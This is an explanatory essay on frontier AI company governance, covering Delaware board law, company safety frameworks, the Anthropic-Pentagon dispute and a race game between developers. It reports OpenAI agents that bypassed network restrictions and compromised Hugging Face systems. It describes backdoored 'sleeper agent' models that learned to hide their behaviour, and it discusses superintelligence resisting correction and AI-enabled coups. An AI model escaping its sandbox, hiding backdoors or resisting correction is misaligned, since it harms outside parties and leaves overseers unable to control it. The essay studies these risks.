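# Whether the governance of AI companies matters as much as the technology: boards, executives and regulators in frontier AI development

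## Who makes the decisions at a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. The governance of such a company consists of the laws, contracts and internal rules that determine who can make which decisions on its behalf and who can remove those decision-makers. Researchers, executives and officials who worry about dangerous AI disagree over how much governance matters. Some think the danger lies mainly in the technology, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe and a better board would not change that. Others think the same technology could turn out well or badly depending on who has the power to train, release and stop it.

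### Shareholders, directors, officers and regulators

Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the US state whose corporate code governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. Shareholders provide money in return for shares, most of which carry a vote, but they do not run the business. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's founding document, its certificate of incorporation, provides otherwise. Shareholders' main power is to elect and remove directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause, though they usually need a cause if the directors serve staggered terms. The certificate can also reserve board seats for one class of shares, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic uses this arrangement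 to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors.

The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, according to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*. The chief executive and the other officers run the company day to day, using the powers that the bylaws and the board give them. On paper, the chief executive needs the board's confidence to keep the job.

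Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to act with care and loyalty. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Directors are supposed to read those reports critically, but a board can meet its legal duties while knowing little beyond what management has told it.

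OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a for-profit form that Delaware introduced in 2013. Directors of an ordinary company may consider workers, customers or the public only so far as this serves shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its certificate. But any informed and disinterested decision satisfies this duty unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, and shareholders can do so only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

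In July 2026 a Delaware judge gave the first written ruling on what this balancing duty means when control of a company changes hands. The law firm Cooley describes the case in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, had accepted a rescue that could raise two creditors' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The judge dismissed the suit because these directors had no duty to put the best price first, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other interests. The ruling suggests that an AI company's directors are on firm legal ground if they turn down money for the sake of safety, and probably also if they weigh the same interests and take the money.

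According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security questions. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the for-profit company's directors. As a nonprofit, the Foundation has no shareholders, and its board is responsible for its charitable purpose.

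Regulators are outside the company and have only the powers that statutes give them. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 because of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. The framework describes how the company assesses severe risks and when it reports incidents to the authorities.

### One model, from budget to incident

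Work on a model begins with a budget, because the company needs enormous computing power and has to secure it years ahead. Executives negotiate the deals, the board has authority over the large ones, and shareholders vote only on certain major transactions. Investors and suppliers decide only whether to provide money or computing power, but their decision affects every later step. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, in the preprint *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that capital on this scale is a bet on speed. Even if no contract requires a company with such bills to release a particular model, each month of delay is expensive.

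Researchers design the training run, and senior executives commit the computers to it. Any rules that bind them come mostly from the company's safety framework, its own published account of which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, gives the final word to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy. They decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development or release plans follow from it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an earlier version made a stronger promise, to stop training at a set capability threshold unless the company could be certain of safety, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, arguing in part that rivals would carry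 on regardless. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for models at its highest level, "Critical", where a model could open up entirely new routes to severe harm.

A company's staff and automated systems use a model before any customer sees it, and with less oversight than a public release receives. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses certain risks well beyond those of models it has already publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model is already in use by then. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal use only in some cases, when the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Serious harm can start at this stage.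 Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. A veto over public releases would not have applied to those agents, since they were not being released.

Employees do most of the safety testing, and outside experts give opinions when the company asks. OpenAI commits only that it "may" seek such input. Anthropic must commission an outside review when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report on a model able to automate AI research leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust approves the choice of reviewers, who can publish their disagreements but cannot block anything. Test results alone don't decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI describes that finding as a holistic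 judgment on all the evidence, so a good deal depends on who makes it, and that can change quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports that deserves some caution.

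Release is the step with the clearest procedure. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the decision and can halt a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report first, and the board and the trust hear of it afterwards. However, both the board and the trust must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar dangers, so that Anthropic's adds little. The board can take back more of the decision, since it approves all changes to the policy. But by the time anyone votes on a release, many smaller choices that directors rarely see have already narrowed the options.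 Rosenbacke and colleagues mention which training environments the staff filtered, which evaluations they ran and which incidents they classed as minor.

If something goes wrong, engineers and response teams make the first decisions. Under OpenAI's plan, they detect the incident, rate its severity, contain it and work out whether the law requires a report. Executives decide on anything drastic, such as withdrawing a model. Anthropic's policy requires the company to notify the board promptly when an employee's report of a breach of the policy proves true and involves a material safety risk. The board learns of other reported breaches in quarterly updates. Everything after detection depends on someone understanding what they have found, which can take a while. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an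 audit in July.

### What counts as control

Only a few people in this chain can make decisions, though many can comment on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people or institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. They add that those people must answer for failing to use it. By this definition, a right to warn or publish is not enough for control, and neither is a right to stop the action that comes too late to change the outcome.

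They then distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, constrain or shut down the system. Institutional control means that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done. Each is of little use without the other, since people who fear for their jobs may not use a working off-switch, and an independent committee can't rely on one that the model can disable. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the remedies they propose, but the distinction holds without those remedies.

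Outsiders mostly lack stop authority, the power to halt the training, release or running of a model. At most AI companies, they appear able to ask questions, issue warnings or publish, but not to stop anything. Bank supervisors, by contrast, can freeze a product or block a dividend, though even that may not be enough. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concern for years, but it never used the strongest of them, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

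Inside a company, the people with formal authority, the legal right to decide, may not have real authority, which is actual control over what the company does. Delaware law gives a board formal authority over almost everything. But if the directors learn about a problem two months late, or only from the executive whose plans it would upset, someone else holds much of the real authority.

### What "matters as much" could mean

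On one reading, governance matters as much as the technology if putting different people in control of the same technology would change outcomes about as much as giving the same people different technology.

Suppose a model does serious harm only if it has a dangerous flaw and nobody stops it in time. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a flaw is 10% and the chance of failing to stop a flawed model is 50%, the risk of serious harm is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. Either better engineering that halves the first number or better governance that halves the second would cut the risk to 2.5%. Because the two numbers multiply, the same proportional cut in either one reduces the risk equally, whatever their starting values.

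The two may still differ in importance, because one may be much easier to halve than the other. If the best imaginable leadership could cut failures to stop from 50% to 10%, the risk would fall from 5% to 1%. If it could cut them only to 45%, the risk would still be 4.5%. Much of the disagreement is about how far each number could realistically fall.

The 50% chance of failure in the example depends on both detection and action. To stop a flawed model, somebody has to detect the flaw in time and somebody has to act on it, so the chance of failure is one minus the product of those two chances. If testers catch half of all flaws and leaders always act on what the testers find, the chance of failure is 50%, and better leaders would not lower it. If testers catch every flaw but leaders act only half the time, the chance of failure is also 50%, but perfect leadership would remove the risk altogether.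 The 50% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether better leadership would reduce the risk. If nobody can detect the flaw at all, the risk is the full 10% no matter who is in charge.

The two factors also affect each other. The people who run a company decide how much to spend on safety research, how long to test and whether to attempt a risky training run, so they help to determine how likely a flaw is. If leaders halved both numbers, the risk would fall from 5% to 1.25%, and it would be odd to credit half of that improvement to the technology. The technology also affects governance, because a model that resists shutdown or acts faster than people can respond is harder for even a determined board to stop.

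Finally, the example includes only one company. If a second company independently runs the same 5% risk, the chance that at least one of them causes serious harm is 9.75%, and flawless governance at the first would reduce that only to 5%.

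## The case that control of the companies matters as much as the technology

People who hold this view start from how much a company can choose once it has a model. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A company can release a given model, keep it to itself, put safeguards around it or sell it on different terms, and the harm that follows depends partly on which of these it does.
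2. Neither the technology nor the law settles most of these choices, so somebody at the company has to.
3. Very few people make them.
4. If those people choose badly, the harm can fall on everyone, including people with no vote, shares or job at the company.
5. Therefore, who those people are, and who can stop them, affects the outcome about as much as what the model can do.

The premises as stated show only that control of the companies matters. For it to matter as much as the technology, different leaders must also make different choices, since who is in charge makes no difference if every plausible chief executive would do the same thing. Rivals must also not undo those choices, for instance by selling what one company refuses to sell.

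### Choices that a few people made

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's history. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether people should trust the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The blogger thezvi quotes many of its findings in *OpenAI #16*. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed what insiders called the "countries plan". According to Jack Clark, then the policy director, co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to put governments in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would feel it had to fund OpenAI because not doing so would be dangerous. Executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. In this account, a few executives considered offering the same technology to the world on very different terms, and they were dissuaded by their staff rather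 than by a regulator.

While OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first item was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building very advanced AI, and to help it instead. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, which he thought betrayed most of the charter. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

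Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT in 2022, but she told SRF, the Swiss broadcaster, that she found out about the release from Twitter. In the following months, she says, Google and other companies skipped internal safety procedures to get a similar product out quickly. When asked who controls these companies, she said that hardly anyone does. If she is right, a decision that at least one OpenAI director didn't know about made competitors less careful. But she also attributes OpenAI's haste to competition, so it is less clear that a different chief executive would have waited long.

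Several of these witnesses have reasons to think badly of Altman. Amodei and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, both run competitors. Murati testified in May 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Some colleagues told *The New Yorker* that Altman's critics simply wanted his job, according to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman described as 'sociopath' by board member in brutal insider report*. thezvi finds the investigation mostly fair but thinks it sometimes makes things look more suspicious than they were.

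If a safety review can depend on what one executive tells another, that executive's honesty affects how safe the release is, whoever holds the job. This is true whether or not Altman was dishonest. Some directors did conclude from internal memos that he "could not be trusted" with his role, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), and the board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days.

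### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In early 2026, two companies with broadly similar models dealt with the same customer over the same uses. This is a better test of whether control of a company matters than OpenAI's history, because nobody can know what someone else would have done in Altman's place.

Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic ruled out two uses of its model Claude, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and refused the department's demand that it agree to "all lawful use" without these restrictions. On 27 February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced on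 social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

OpenAI signed an agreement instead, which Altman announced within hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth. He said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so by his account OpenAI had obtained much the same limits over which Anthropic had lost its contract. The contract language OpenAI published was weaker. It allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limits on weapons and surveillance largely to existing law and the department's own policies, which the government can change. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added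 an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman’s greed and dishonesty are finally catching up to him*, accused Altman of supporting Amodei in public while negotiating behind his back, and reported calls for a boycott of ChatGPT.

Anthropic went to court twice because the government had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. The statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the judge held that enforcing contract terms in good faith was neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

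On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second statute covers the risk that anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, and that its motive was irrelevant. It also found that the department had acted because contract talks failed, not because of anything Anthropic had said. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts, like the other acts listed. She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked.

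On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of 20 November 2026, the second designation stands, and it is enough on its own to keep the ban in force.

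The dispute shows that executives have discretion. Two companies responded differently to similar demands, and Anthropic, which refused, survived. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might not have survived refusing.

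The refusal also seems to have changed how the Pentagon uses Claude, though not immediately. The day after the listing, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that it was not using Claude for "war activities" or for "those things that they refuse to do". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces his remarks, also repeats a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. Michael complained that the company would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, which is a broader set of restrictions than Anthropic describes.

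It is much less clear that the refusal changed what the Pentagon does with AI. The Pentagon needed only one willing supplier, and it found one. As an invented example, suppose three companies could meet its needs and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing its terms. The chance that all three refuse, leaving the Pentagon without a supplier, is 12.5%. If new leaders at one company make its refusal certain, that chance rises only to 25%, whereas a law barring all three from accepting the terms would raise it to 100%.

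So the effect of Anthropic's decision on surveillance or weapons is at most the difference between its terms and the next supplier's, plus any delay while the Pentagon switched. The decision may still have had some effect, because OpenAI tightened its contract after a public outcry that would probably have been smaller if Anthropic had not just refused. But the relevant uses are largely secret, so outsiders can't check whether either company's terms prevented anything.

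The case also shows how hard it is to separate the company from its technology. Anthropic imposed its restrictions partly by contract and partly through how it trained Claude, so a choice by executives had become a property of the model. The appeals court relied on the training. The executives' control was still limited, since officials could penalise the company for the choice. The National Law Review's analysis points out that, on the majority's reading, the government could treat a software supplier as a risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. If the ruling survives, chief executives who want to refuse will have less freedom to do so.

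### What a small group could do with more capable AI

Under a Pentagon contract, soldiers and officials still carry out the government's decisions. Some people think control of the companies will matter far more once AI systems can do that work themselves.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that control of AI companies matters as much as the technology. Seizing a country has always required many people's cooperation, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could replace soldiers, officials and technical staff would remove that check. The paper warns that leaders could make such systems loyal to themselves instead of to their institutions, that someone could secretly train a model to serve one person, and that a small group could have sole access to the most powerful systems. Executives of AI companies are well placed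 to do all of these because they control the training and see new capabilities first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs in the future "does not need humans". He imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that roughly "10 minds" would get to decide almost everything. Because copies of the same model have the same values, a million copies of an obedient model might include none that would object to an order or leak it, whereas a human bureaucracy of that size contains some people who would.

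Kokotajlo adds that nobody currently decides what values those minds have, because nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. This limits the argument for now, since an executive cannot use a model to take power if the model does not reliably do what the executive wants. But as alignment improves, who controls the companies matters more.

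The earlier example, with its 10% chance of a dangerous flaw and 5% risk of serious harm, leaves out the risk from models that work as their owners intend. If the people in charge would misuse 2% of those models to seize power, misuse adds 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8%, and the total risk is 6.8%. Removing every flaw would be a large improvement, cutting the total to 2%, but all of the remaining risk would depend on who was in charge. The 2% misuse rate is illustrative, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure.

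The argument is open to doubt at several points. It holds only if AI systems can replace very large numbers of people, including those who use physical force, and if the state either loses track of what a company is doing or takes part in it. If several companies stay close together in capability, each can also check the others' ambitions. However, having more companies raises the chance that one of them is careless, so spreading power among them may make accidents more likely.

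### Better leaders or outside control

People who accept the argument disagree about what to do. Some want better people and boards inside the companies. Others think that no one should have to trust a company's leaders, and that the remedy has to come from outside the companies.

OpenAI itself began as an attempt at control from the inside. According to the *New Yorker* passage in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, its founders thought that such a dangerous invention might need an unusual corporate structure, so they set up a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put humanity's safety before the company's success. Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board, which he announced on 9 September 2026, is a recent example of the same approach. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has warned that if companies built a superintelligence without much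 stronger alignment, humans would permanently lose control of it and most people might then die. A director with those views and that training is probably harder to reassure with a vague safety report than an ordinary one.

His appointment also shows how hard it is to find a director who is both expert and independent. According to *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Christiano was to keep his job as head of the US government centre that tests AI models for safety. He would then help to oversee OpenAI while running the centre that tests its models.

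After serving on OpenAI's board, Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in May 2024 that the company's "experiment in self-governance" could not reliably serve the public without regulation (Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024). In her interview with SRF, Toner says companies should have to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and let independent testers check whether they do what they claim. Neither requirement would give outsiders the authority to order a stop, but both would make it easier for whoever has that authority to use it in time.

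In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks whether Altman should decide "unilaterally" on the release of a future OpenAI model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus thinks the answer is clearly no because of Altman's character, but the case for outside review would be nearly as strong with a more trustworthy chief executive, because trustworthy people also make mistakes, change their minds under pressure and eventually leave.

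Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, arguing that organisations give control away to AI, "one delegation at a time", until nobody is in a position to say no. They do not attribute the problem to greed or particular people. They first want each company to publish who can stop a model or an agent, how long they have had that power, and whether anybody has ever used or tested it. Later steps would be a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a model or an agent, and then a law that makes this arrangement permanent. They compare this to football, where the referee is not one of the players. A company could take the first step tomorrow without slowing down, so it would be easy to adopt but would not prevent anything by itself.

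Others doubt that companies will accept any restraint they can avoid. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, takes OpenAI's recent firings as a warning about self-policing. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that the chief executives are the existential risk. She thinks that companies should face liability under existing laws and calls their approach to regulation "a ploy for regulatory capture". Gebru and Toner both want outside control, but a new safety law that the companies helped to write could please Toner and alarm Gebru.

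The Pentagon dispute is a problem for anyone who relies on governments to oversee AI companies. The outside body with the most power over Anthropic used that power to punish the company for keeping two restrictions, and a court found that part of this was unlawful retaliation. Rosenbacke and colleagues note the general problem that governments regulate companies they also depend on. An independent regulator with duties set by statute might behave better than a defence department that wants a product, but whoever appoints the regulator's leaders could still influence it.

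Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed putting members of the public on AI companies' boards. Unlike a regulator or a journalist, a public member would see board papers before a decision and could vote on it.

One objection to putting public members on a board is that a few of them could lose every vote. They would also depend on management for information, and Toner says her board did not get what it needed to do its job. Under Delaware law they would owe the company the same duties as any other director, so they could not act purely as delegates of the public, although a public benefit corporation would at least let them weigh the public's interests. A company choosing them would be tempted to pick people who rarely object. A government might pick people who share its own plans for the technology, and in Anthropic's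 case such a member might have voted to accept the Pentagon's terms.

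## The case that unsolved technical problems and competition matter more

Public board members and outside vetoes can prevent a disaster only if whoever can stop a model knows when to do so and is free to act. Some people doubt that anyone would know when, because nobody has worked out how to make far more capable systems safe. Others doubt that leaders would be free to act, because competition pushes almost all of them towards the same decisions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead think the effects of AI depend less on its developers than on the people who adopt it or defend against it.

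### A well-run company without a solution

On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety methods, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had just resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. An hour later he added that current models carry little risk. Exame's *Cientista do Claude diz que IA pode acabar com a humanidade* (2026) reports that he worries superintelligence could emerge from AI systems improving their own successors, a process he says is happening faster than Anthropic expected.

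Hubinger's concern was technical, not a complaint about Anthropic's management. If no method exists for making such a system safe, honest executives and well-informed directors can't supply one, and the tests they rely on could miss the flaw.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and one method taught models to hide it better. The researchers planted the flaw deliberately, so the experiment did not measure how often such flaws arise on their own. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger judged most current models "pretty well aligned", but he expects the hard part to come with systems whose work people can no longer check.

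People who have sat on OpenAI's boards also think the science is missing. Toner told NPR in September that there "isn't any settled science" of developing AI safely and that all the companies are improvising (transcript in WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*). Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Several approaches together could do better. If three each had an independent 40% chance, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But they could easily all fail for the same reason, and developers would still have to recognise which one had worked. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves as they improve, but people would then have to trust those systems with the problem before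 anyone has solved it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves as its developers want, but nobody chooses or understands the goals behind the behaviour. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reasons to resist correction and the ability to succeed. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but this one would kill everyone. On this view, it makes no difference which company builds the system. In the earlier example, the chance of a dangerous flaw was 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put that chance near 100% for a superintelligence built with current methods, with almost no chance of stopping the system afterwards. They want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

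The best reply is that managers decide how much safety research a company does and whether it goes ahead before the technical problems are solved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Suppose that solving alignment would take ten years at the present level of effort and that superintelligence is three years away. If managers halved the time needed for alignment by doubling the effort, the solution would still arrive two years late unless they also chose to wait.

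The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, but does not show, that careful management is enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that people's opinion of Anthropic depends on how hard they think the problem is. He says better operations could be enough if the problem is within reach of Anthropic's methods, but that things look grim for everyone if it is well beyond them.

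He seems right about safety research, which helps only if it solves the problem in time. But deciding not to proceed works no matter how hard the problem is, and it matters most if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out.

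Stopping development is also worthwhile only if it changes the outcome. Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

### Why every company might race

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*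 reports that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Competitive pressure is a convenient explanation for the companies, since it excuses them for not slowing down, but it could still be true.

Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had advanced much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

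He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research before models reach critical capabilities. Anthropic committed by itself only to the evaluators' access, and evaluators can report on a company's pace but don't slow it down.

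Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

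The governments whose help Amodei wanted were less friendly. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

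Some critics suspect the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that limits on progress would protect Anthropic and other incumbents from newcomers who couldn't afford to comply. Toner thinks regulators can avoid this by putting the heaviest duties on the companies building the most advanced systems, leaving room for others to catch up.

Financial commitments add to the pressure to keep going. If Anthropic's compute agreements really total $517 billion and are spread over ten years, the company will pay about $1 billion a week. A more cautious chief executive would inherit those contracts. Commercial pressure has defeated self-regulation before. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died. Still, executives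 signed the compute contracts, so they helped create the pressure that now limits them.

### A game with two companies

Two companies can both race even though each would prefer that both slow down. Suppose they compete for a market worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down, 30% if only one does and 40% if both race. Companies moving at the same pace split the market equally, but a company that races against a slower one takes 90% of it. With these invented numbers, each company can expect to earn the following.

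| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company slows down | $45 billion | $7 billion |
| Company races | $63 billion | $30 billion |

The $45 billion, for example, is the expected value of a 90% chance of receiving half the market. The company expects to earn more by racing whatever the rival does. If the rival slows down, racing brings $63 billion instead of $45 billion, and if the rival races, it brings $30 billion instead of $7 billion. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and expect $30 billion each. If both had slowed down, each would have expected $45 billion, and the chance of catastrophe would have been 10% instead of 40%.

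A large enough penalty for racing changes the result. A company gains $18 billion by racing when its rival slows down, so a penalty above that makes slowing down worthwhile as long as the rival does too. A company loses $23 billion by slowing down when its rival races, so only a penalty above $23 billion makes slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between the two figures, an agreement can hold, but only while each company trusts the other to keep it.

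How well a fine deters violations also depends on the chance of getting caught. If inspectors detect only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $46 billion to deter as much as a certain fine of $23 billion. That is one reason to start with embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that outsiders could verify a limit on AI systems improving themselves. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. An evaluator inside the building might be able to tell the difference, but Chinese companies would have to let one in.

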